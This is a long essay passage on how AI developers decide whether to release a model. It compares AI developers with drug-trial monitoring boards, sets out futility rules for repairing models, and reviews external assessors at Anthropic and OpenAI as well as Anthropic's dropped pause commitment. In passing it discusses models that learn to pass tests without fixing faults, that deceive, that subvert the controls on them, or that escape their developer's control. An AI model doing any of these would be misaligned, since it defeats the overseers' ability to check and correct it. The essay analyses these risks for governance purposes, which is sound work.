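The monitoring board recommended stopping, and Biogen ended both trials in March 2019. The futility check had used data up to December 2018, when 1,748 patients had had time to finish; by the shutdown, 2,066 had. In October, Biogen (2019) announced that EMERGE had met its main goal after all (p = 0.01) and that the company would apply for approval. ENGAGE had still failed. Biogen attributed the new result largely to greater exposure to the high dose, partly because changes to the trial rules had let more patients receive it.

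The FDA worked unusually closely with the company on the application. In *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), staff of the House Oversight and Reform Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the two in a year. In November 2020, none of the eleven members of the FDA's outside advisory panel voted for approval. After an internal FDA council also responded unfavourably in April 2021, the agency switched to accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market based on an effect reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For aducanumab, that effect was removing amyloid plaque from the brain. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021, and three of the advisers resigned in protest.

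Biogen had estimated that annual sales of aducanumab might peak at $18 billion, but the drug earned $3 million in 2021. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, then restricted coverage to patients in approved studies. In January 2024, Biogen discontinued the drug and ended the trial that was supposed to confirm its benefit (Biogen, 2024). The company cited the time and investment the trial would need and likely advances in the field, and said the decision was unrelated to safety or efficacy.

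There are good reasons to think the futility rule was wrong. Gallo and Roychoudhury calculated how often a similar rule would stop a trial of a drug that works as well as hoped. If the drug works equally well in both trials, each has a 4.6% chance of reaching the futility threshold, but if it works in only one, that trial's chance is 17%. The change in dosing also made earlier patients a poor guide to later ones, and Emerson would have dropped the futility check after that change. The rule was non-binding, so the board and Biogen could have continued to a later check. In June 2019, the FDA told Biogen that it would have been more appropriate not to declare futility.

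There are also good reasons to think the reversal was wrong. Biogen focused on the better of two trials after seeing both results. Emerson points out that this raises the false-positive rate for EMERGE from 1% to at least 2%. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did worse than those on the low dose, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that patients needed more of the drug. The FDA's own statistician, Tristan Massie, saw "no compelling, substantial evidence" of an effect and called for another study, according to RAPS's *adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports that Massie suggested the EMERGE result might have come partly from unusually fast decline in the placebo group and partly from side effects that revealed who was taking the drug.

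These criticisms are compatible, and Emerson makes both. If the trials should not have stopped, they ended without an answer, and getting one required a new trial. The FDA did require one, but it gave Biogen until 2029 to complete it and allowed sales in the meantime. Biogen ended that trial early, with the central question still open.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by stopping its tests, finding a more favourable way to analyse the results, and releasing the model. If a futility decision turns out to rest on a bad assumption, the developer should reopen testing, but release the model only if it passes new tests under criteria registered beforehand. Otherwise, the launch team has a reason after every refusal to search the old data for an analysis that reverses it.

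### When the model can be repaired

The comparison with drugs fails because a drug normally stays the same during a trial, while engineers can repair a model. The change in aducanumab's dosing made a forecast based on earlier patients unreliable, and retraining can change a model far more. A developer can use conditional power to estimate whether the current version is likely to pass, but not whether a retrained version will.

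A mistaken stop also does less damage at a deployment gate than in a drug trial. Ending a trial is usually irreversible because the researchers can't easily bring the patients back. A developer can store a model and resume testing months later, so the main loss is delay. A gate for dangerous models can therefore use a stricter futility rule than most drug trials do, but a refusal that is easy to undo also needs better protection against pressure.

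A developer deciding whether to keep repairing a model needs to estimate the chance that another repair will work. Suppose, hypothetically, that engineers can't fix half of all serious faults, however often they try, and that each attempt to fix one of the others works half the time. Suppose also that a repaired model always passes the gate, while a model that still has its fault passes 5% of the time because the tests miss it.

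| Failed repairs so far | Chance that the next repair works | Share of models passing after that repair that are still unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 13% |
| 1 | 17% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 31% |
| 3 | 6% | 46% |
| 4 | 3% | 62% |

Each failed repair makes it more likely that the fault is one the engineers can't fix. A developer that gave up when the chance of success fell below 10% would allow three repairs. The last column gives a stronger reason to stop. After four failed repairs, a pass would be more likely to occur because the tests missed the fault than because the repair worked. Shrinking the error allowance for each new version would fix this only if the false passes came from luck in sampling, not if a repair had taught the model to pass the tests without removing the fault.

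No developer knows these probabilities precisely, so a practical rule has to count something people can observe. Attempts are the easiest to count from a log, but a limit on attempts encourages engineers to combine many changes in one submission, which makes it harder to tell which change worked. Time is harder to manipulate, and a time limit fits well with the expiry date of a hold. However, a developer learns nothing about whether the fault is fixable from a month spent waiting for outside experts, and a deadline may encourage a hurried repair.

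Failures that return after a fix are more informative. If engineers train a model to resist a jailbreak and a reworded version still works, the training probably covered the examples without removing the underlying weakness. It can be hard to decide whether two failures are the same, and a team that wants another chance will be inclined to call the second one new, so someone outside the repair team should define the categories before testing starts. Counting only repeated failures would also miss a model that fails in a different way each time, which is still a reason for concern.

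A combined rule would cover more of these cases. For example, a developer could refuse a model after three failed repairs, after 90 days, or when the same kind of failure returns a second time, whichever happens first. The right numbers depend on how serious the danger is and how reliable the tests are. Engineers could keep studying the refused model to learn what went wrong, but the results should not count towards its release.

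No AI developer appears to have published a futility rule, meaning a rule for when to stop trying to fix a model. METR compared twelve safety frameworks, and the clauses it quotes set no limit on how many times or for how long a developer may try. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can give up on a release without such a rule, but it gives outsiders little basis for predicting when the company would do so again.

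## Who should hold the power to stop a release?

In 2019, Biogen followed an independent board's advice to end its aducanumab trials, though it was free to reject that advice. A futility rule, like any other rule at a gate, needs someone who will apply it when the company would rather continue. Clinical researchers have worked on this problem since the 1960s, and they usually address it by showing the results to people who gain nothing if the product succeeds.

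### How a monitoring board works

The FDA issued its guidance on monitoring boards in 2006 and published a draft replacement in February 2024. US rules require a board only for certain emergency trials in which patients can't give consent, but the FDA recommends one for large trials that measure deaths or other serious harm.

The sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, appoints and pays the board's members. They include doctors who specialise in the disease, at least one statistician, and sometimes an ethicist. They should have no shares in the company or other important stake in the result. The board and the sponsor agree on a charter before the board sees any comparison of the treatments. The charter sets the meeting schedule, the stopping boundaries, who may attend meetings, and who receives which data.

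Each meeting starts with an open session, where the sponsor's staff can discuss recruitment, missing data and other matters that don't reveal which treatment is doing better. The staff then leave, and the board compares the groups in a closed session. Ideally, the statistician who prepares that comparison also works outside the company. A sponsor that knew its drug was slightly behind might change the trial to favor the drug, and doctors who knew might stop enrolling patients. Afterwards, the board recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, normally without giving the figures.

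The sponsor can formally reject a board's recommendation, though open rejections seem to be rare. A sponsor that hasn't seen the data can't easily argue with people who have. The FDA also expects sponsors to report recommendations that concern patients' safety, and the agency can halt the trial itself. The rate at which sponsors accept recommendations would still overstate the boards' power if members avoided recommendations they expected the sponsor to reject.

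A monitoring board adds a second way to stop a trial, because the sponsor can still stop it without the board's agreement. In 2004, the US National Institutes of Health ended a large trial of oestrogen in older women after the trial's board had failed to agree on whether to stop.

Boards have the most influence when someone other than the sponsor hears their objections. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a US trial. The trial's board told the company and the government agencies supporting the trial that the figure might rest on outdated data, and one of the agencies made the concern public within a day. AstraZeneca published a corrected figure of 76% that week. Because the board had also told the agencies, the company could not have kept the disagreement private.

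### The CAST trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them believing this would save lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested that belief in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which also included a third drug, moricizine.

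The design favoured the drugs. Patients first tried them openly, and only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed went on to the main comparison, in which they received either that drug or a placebo. At first, the monitoring board saw the two groups only under code labels. When deaths in one group had moved far ahead of the other, the board learned that this was the group taking the drugs. It recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, and the institute did so in April 1989. Echt and colleagues published the full count in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991, covering an average of ten months per patient:

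| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. An individual doctor could hardly have noticed, because some deaths were expected after a heart attack. Among 20 such patients, one or two would have died on the drugs, and probably one or none without them. Only someone who could compare the two groups across all the hospitals could see the difference.

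The board let the moricizine comparison continue, since the evidence against the other two drugs didn't settle the question for the third. Researchers changed the protocol and stopped that trial too in 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who weren't taking it.

CAST is strong evidence that a board can detect harm that experts don't expect. It is weaker evidence that a sponsor will obey the board, because CAST's sponsor was a government institute with no drug to sell. An AI developer told not to release a model does have a product to sell, so its position is much closer to Biogen's.

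### Who signs off at AI developers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depends heavily on the people it advises, and the chief executive can reject its recommendations. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms that the leadership may renew, so a member who objects too often can lose the seat within a year. The leadership can also decide without the group, so the group can't "filibuster" a release by delaying its answer.

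The framework gives the group three options when it reviews safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones or different conditions for deployment. The list doesn't include recommending that OpenAI never release the model. The group also has to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while dealing with the risk. This is sensible for an engineering team, but it discourages the group from recommending against a release, because stopping a release is meant to be disruptive.

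OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive where necessary, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. But a release goes ahead unless the board acts, so a model can be released because the committee heard about a problem late or couldn't agree.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy. The company publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months, and these two judge whether the report's assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect directors.

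The order changes when marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what other available models already cause, plays a major role in the argument for going ahead. The board and the Trust must then approve the report explicitly. This is a real second lock, and Anthropic put it where a company is most likely to fool itself, since "others are doing it anyway" can justify almost anything. But the lock depends on how the company frames its argument. If it justified a high risk by the model's benefits, without relying much on competitors, the chief executive and the officer could approve it alone. (Separate clauses commit Anthropic to certain delays depending on what its competitors do.)

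Anthropic also lets many people check the decision. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, staff can report violations anonymously, and a complaint about the officer can go to a board member. None of these people can stop a release, but a weak argument is harder to hide when so many colleagues can read it.

Google DeepMind doesn't say which body serves as its governance function, although the February 2025 version of its framework named several internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, as examples of bodies that might approve a response. Outsiders can't tell whether the people who approve a safety case are also responsible for the product's launch.

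### What METR could check at Anthropic

An outside reviewer can test a developer's reasoning without authority over the release. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment.

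METR based its review entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, so it had to rely on Anthropic's account of its own tests. METR called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments, and its conclusions stayed the same.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a layered argument, including the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the skills needed to do harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment. If every claim were well supported, the argument could still hold even if one turned out to be false.

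METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

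The conclusion is reassuring about the July models, but it rests on their limited ability, and that argument gets weaker with every more capable model. The layers that would have to replace it are the ones METR doubted. Under Anthropic's own policy, a case can rest heavily on capability limits at first but is expected to need more evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

METR's access then improved. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff company computers, desks and nearly the same use of internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic also said it would have no veto over their risk analysis. Three weeks later, METR published a separate high-access study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's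 Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Greater access made METR's conclusions better informed but harder for others to check. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, for which METR had seen only a report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that, in the November study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The list helps readers judge roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they still cannot check the redacted evidence.

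Outside review can change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR then issued an updated review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. But these reviews come too late to work as a gate. METR published the October review more than three months after the date on which the July models were current.

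### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and use by staff. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests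 capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) therefore compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI approves each team member and provides computing power and a workspace, but pays no fee.

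If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce starts with its contact at OpenAI and can then appeal to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. If those steps don't resolve a concern, Transluce can also take it to the committee directly.

Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A deployment gate mostly deals with unreleased models, so the public would not learn of a serious problem from Transluce while the decision was still open. However, the committee will receive the full findings, and the board can reverse a release. An outsider's warning could therefore stop a model if it arrives in time and the board acts on it.

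Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, protect it in a different way. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. A company can still keep a damaging fact out of the report by declining to confirm it, but readers can learn that it withheld something.

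Critics think the access is too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could easily deter a worried employee, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that one of them linked to contact with METR.

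OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it plans a broader assessment in early 2027. The programme is a first step that gives outsiders evidence they could not otherwise have seen, but it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

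### Who sees, appoints, pays, publishes and stops

| Body | Who sees the data | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can publish | Who can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial monitoring board | The board, while the sponsor can't | Sponsor | Sponsor | Usually the researchers, after the trial | Sponsor, on the board's advice; regulators |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The group and the leadership | Leadership | OpenAI | OpenAI | Leadership; the board can reverse it |
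| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Both, and at least 200 staff | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with redactions | Both; also the board and Trust if marginal risk is central |
| Google DeepMind's governance function | Google | Google | Google | Google | The governance function |
| METR's October review | METR, but only Anthropic's report | Anthropic engaged METR | METR's donors | METR, unless Anthropic vetoed it | Anthropic |
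| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, within agreed limits | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | Transluce, except on internal models | OpenAI |

A monitoring board is less independent on paper than its reputation suggests. The company whose product it judges chooses and pays its members, just as OpenAI's leadership chooses the members of the Safety Advisory Group. The way members are chosen and paid is worth improving, and a field experiment with Indian pollution auditors found that changing who paid them made their reports more honest. But appointment and pay can't explain why boards work better than internal committees.

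A trial monitoring board's independence is more likely to come from its members' other jobs and from keeping the results hidden from the sponsor. A cardiologist who recommends stopping a trial still works at the same hospital the next day, but a member of an internal safety group has to keep working with the colleagues whose launch the group just delayed. Because the board meets in closed session, the sponsor also can't prepare a defence before the board decides. At an AI company, the staff who want to release a model usually know the results before anyone else.

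A developer can't copy the closed session completely, because engineers need to see failures to fix them. But it could let an outside group hold one set of final tests, run them on each candidate model, and report only the verdict and the kind of failure. The developer would still have full knowledge of its own tests, but it would learn nothing about the results that decide the release until the outside group reached its verdict.

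### Objections to outside control

Few people outside the leading companies know enough to judge a frontier model, and many of those who do have friends inside them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too closely connected to Anthropic and has too few staff. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR is now assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a single blind spot could affect both companies.

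Medicine has a milder form of the shortage, since specialists in a disease tend to know one another, and it relies on disclosure and strict rules about money. Anthropic's policy applies some of this to the formal external reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or a family, romantic or shared-housing relationship with anyone there, though the list does not include friendship. The Trust must approve the reviewers. The policy requires such a review only when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information, but the Trust can request one at any time.

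A board also needs fewer specialists if the developer has written good criteria in advance. A statistician from another field can check whether the log includes every attempt, whether the error allowance has run out, and whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing the results. The board does need a specialist to judge whether a jailbreak test resembles a real attack, but one or two on a board of five might be enough.

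Outsiders can also be slow. Anthropic asks its formal reviewers to comment within 30 days, and OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after its first official doubt about the model. A reviewer who started from nothing on the first day would have missed the decision. A standing board avoids much of this delay because its members already know the tests and have a meeting scheduled. Embedded assessors also save time because they know the systems, which may be the best reason to embed them permanently instead of for six weeks. Some delay will remain, but a safety case too complicated for a prepared board to check in a few weeks is arguably a reason to hold the model.

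Secrecy is a more serious concern. A reviewer who sees how a company trains its models could leak valuable methods to a competitor or a hostile government, and even an honest report could reveal them by accident. But a reviewer can have access to information without the right to publish it. Monitoring boards see almost everything and publish almost nothing during a trial, yet they have influence because the sponsor must respond to their recommendation. A release board could likewise publish a one-word verdict and send its reasons to the company's directors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, it had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Four competitors therefore gave the same outsiders access, and METR could still publish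 a useful report.

### Giving two groups a veto

The best arrangement is probably to require two approvals, one from the company's leadership and one from a board that doesn't report to it. Either could then stop a release on its own. OpenAI's current rule instead lets the leadership proceed without the advisory group, and the directors have to intervene to prevent a release.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that each of the two would approve 20% of unsafe models and reject 10% of safe ones. If their errors were independent, they would together approve only 4% of the unsafe models:

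$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$$

They would also block 19% of the safe models, since $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. That is worth accepting for a model that might cause a catastrophe but not for a minor update, so the second approval should apply only above a capability threshold. Someone outside the product team should decide whether a model has crossed it.

The benefit depends on the two groups making independent errors. If the board reads only the report that the leadership accepted, it may notice a quarter of the unsafe models that the leadership missed, and together they would still approve 15% of unsafe models. METR's October review had this weakness, because METR could question Anthropic's reasoning but could not look for evidence that the report had left out. The second group therefore needs its own tests and the right to question staff privately, or its approval adds little.

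The company's directors, not its executives, should appoint the board that reviews releases, for terms long enough to outlast several launches. The board's charter should list "refuse" as a possible verdict and specify that a release stays on hold if the board gives no verdict. If the company allows its directors to override a refusal, they should have to disclose the override immediately so that they face public scrutiny, but they could keep the technical reasons secret to avoid revealing how the model works.

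Gyges's strongest objection also applies to this design. Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, and a developer could dissolve a release board or rewrite its charter as soon as it received an unwelcome verdict. A drug company can't escape oversight by dismissing its monitoring board, because the FDA can still stop the trial. Unless the law requires the audit, an AI developer's board has power only while the developer allows it.

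## Can a company bind itself to stop?

If a developer can dismiss its own release board, nobody can enforce its promise to obey that board. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, analysed such promises in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one example, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to let his victim go. The victim promises not to tell the police, but both men know that once free he would have no reason to keep quiet. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to a crime of his own, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that going to the police would hurt them both. This is a precommitment, a step someone takes now so that choosing differently later would be harmful to them or impossible.

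Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a government that wants the best for its citizens has this problem. A government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain might announce that it will never build dams there. But once enough people have built houses there, building dams becomes the best policy. People foresee this, so they ignore the announcement and build. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because it was best when it was made but no longer is when the time comes to carry it out.

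### The price of keeping a promise

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its next model will be too dangerous to release with the safeguards it has. If that happens, the company would lose 10 units of value in business by pausing, or 4 units by releasing, counting lawsuits, damage to its reputation and whatever weight it gives to harm to others. If employees, customers and lawmakers believe a promise to pause, their trust is worth 3 units to the company now.

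| Policy | Expected value at the start | Further loss if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No promise, and release | −0.8 | 4 |
| Promise that others believe, and pause | 3 − 2 = 1 | 10 |
| Promise that others believe, and release anyway | 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 | 4 |

At the start, promising to pause and then doing so is better than making no promise. If the model does turn out to be dangerous, the company already has the trust, and releasing the model costs it 6 less than pausing. Anyone who works this out will withhold their trust, and the company ends up with −0.8 instead of 1. It needs some way to make breaking the promise expensive. If $C$ is the cost of pausing, $H$ the company's loss from releasing and $B$ the penalty for breaking its word, it will pause when

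$$C < H + B$$

Here $B$ has to be more than 6. A company that cares a great deal about harm has a larger $H$ and may need no penalty, but outsiders can't easily tell which companies those are.

What competitors do affects both sides of the inequality. If they paused too, the company might lose only 3 by pausing, and it would pause without any penalty. If a competitor were about to release an equally dangerous model, the company might decide that its own release would add only 1 to its losses, and the penalty would have to exceed 9 to make it pause. Anthropic, which had promised to pause, believed it was in the second situation.

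### Anthropic's promise, 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The policy made a narrow exception. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. A footnote in version 2 broadened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

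Even with that footnote, Anthropic opened version 2.2, in May 2025, by calling the policy "a public commitment" not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place. In that version, it also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop, the same month it first put that standard into effect. Anthropic argued that the relevant danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, not from the few employees who might be able to steal it. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't know whether the company would have made it if the original standard had been easy to meet.

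On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Anthropic admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which replaced that threshold with a much higher one and dropped the promise to pause.

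Version 3.4, in force since July, contains narrower promises that depend on competitors. Most of them apply only to a "highly capable" model, one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost or that helps double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
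| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close and its safeguards are weak or unknown | Nothing specific |

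Anthropic's own list omits the situation in the last row, which is the one the company considers likely. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and since April its policy has stated that the company may pause whenever it sees fit. Anthropic always had that freedom, so the statement does not commit it to anything. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on December 2.

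### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it released version 3.0. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. For example, a RAND report had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

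Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, gives a more revealing reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without a pause that might last years, or something equally slow. Staff judging whether a model had crossed a threshold therefore knew that a "yes" could halt the company, which distorted their assessments.

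This is a serious problem for any binding promise. A heavy penalty for ignoring a refusal makes the company more likely to obey it, but also gives the company a reason to make sure the gate never refuses. One way to protect the assessment is to remove the consequence of a refusal. Another is to give the assessment to people who don't suffer that consequence, which would have let Anthropic keep its promise.

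The argument about the least careful developers depends on how competitors respond to a pause. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone, some companies close behind it would treat the pause as an opportunity, and he thinks that in the political climate of early 2026 a pause would have made Anthropic look alarmist. Williams and Freund think a pause could have shown that the company took the danger seriously and pushed others to act. There is now a little evidence on the financial cost. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. A short pause alone clearly didn't frighten investors, though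 they may have been reacting to something else, and six weeks is far shorter than the years Karnofsky feared.

### The critics' case

Many people had understood the old policy as a firm promise. One critic wrote that Anthropic employees had described it that way more than a dozen times and had contrasted it with vaguer assurances about not speeding up AI progress. Another wrote that many people had relied on the promise, including in career decisions. Karnofsky guessed there was some truth in such accounts but had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He also wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

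More basically, the critics argue that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment when the time comes to keep it. Under the old policy, the most important condition for a pause was that Anthropic's leaders still thought pausing was a good idea, and the company never wrote that condition down.

Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions, and that such policies were meant to include some kind of exception from the start. When METR proposed them in 2023, it suggested that developers could continue if less careful competitors were rushing ahead, provided that they told their staff, their board and the authorities that their work was no longer safe. But METR's proposal also supports the critics, because Anthropic could have kept its promise and used the exception if needed. It would then have had to make its case to the government when the danger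 arose. Karnofsky thought this option was defensible but rejected it, partly because safety teams were already planning around targets they couldn't reach instead of doing work that would have reduced more risk.

The promise was easy to make in 2023, when the models that would trigger it were years away, and it became harder to keep as they approached. In the meantime, the company had benefited from its reputation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. A time-inconsistent promise would be expected to develop this way even without bad faith, although Anthropic withdrew its promise openly and before any model had clearly triggered it.

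Williams and Freund of GovAI first reacted rather negatively to the new version, because dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. As they studied it, they came to a more positive view, partly because the company kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports, and partly because they had never thought it likely to pause. They think openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company wouldn't follow. They still worry that other developers will drop similar promises without adding the same transparency.

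They also point out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two rules might lead to similar safeguards. But Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in, and then the starting point matters a great deal.

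### Competitor clauses and marginal risk

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has a clause of this kind. If OpenAI confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It must judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, which applied even before a competitor had crossed a threshold. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may be changed or removed.

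Both companies justify such clauses by marginal risk. This argument can be sound for misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever model gives it most readily, so if a capable model without safeguards is already free to download, strict safeguards on another model prevent little harm.

The argument is much weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because one company's accident doesn't replace another's. If two developers each run an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.75%. The second developer almost doubles the risk and can't justify doing so by pointing to the first developer's recklessness.

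Small increases in risk also accumulate. If five developers in turn each raise the total risk by 10%, and each considers that increase marginal, together they raise it by 61%. A rule that a developer must stay safer than its worst competitor doesn't prevent this, because it lets them all settle just above the lowest standard in the industry. A developer could avoid the problem by adding a fixed limit on its own risk that applies whatever its competitors do.

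### How firm are the published promises?

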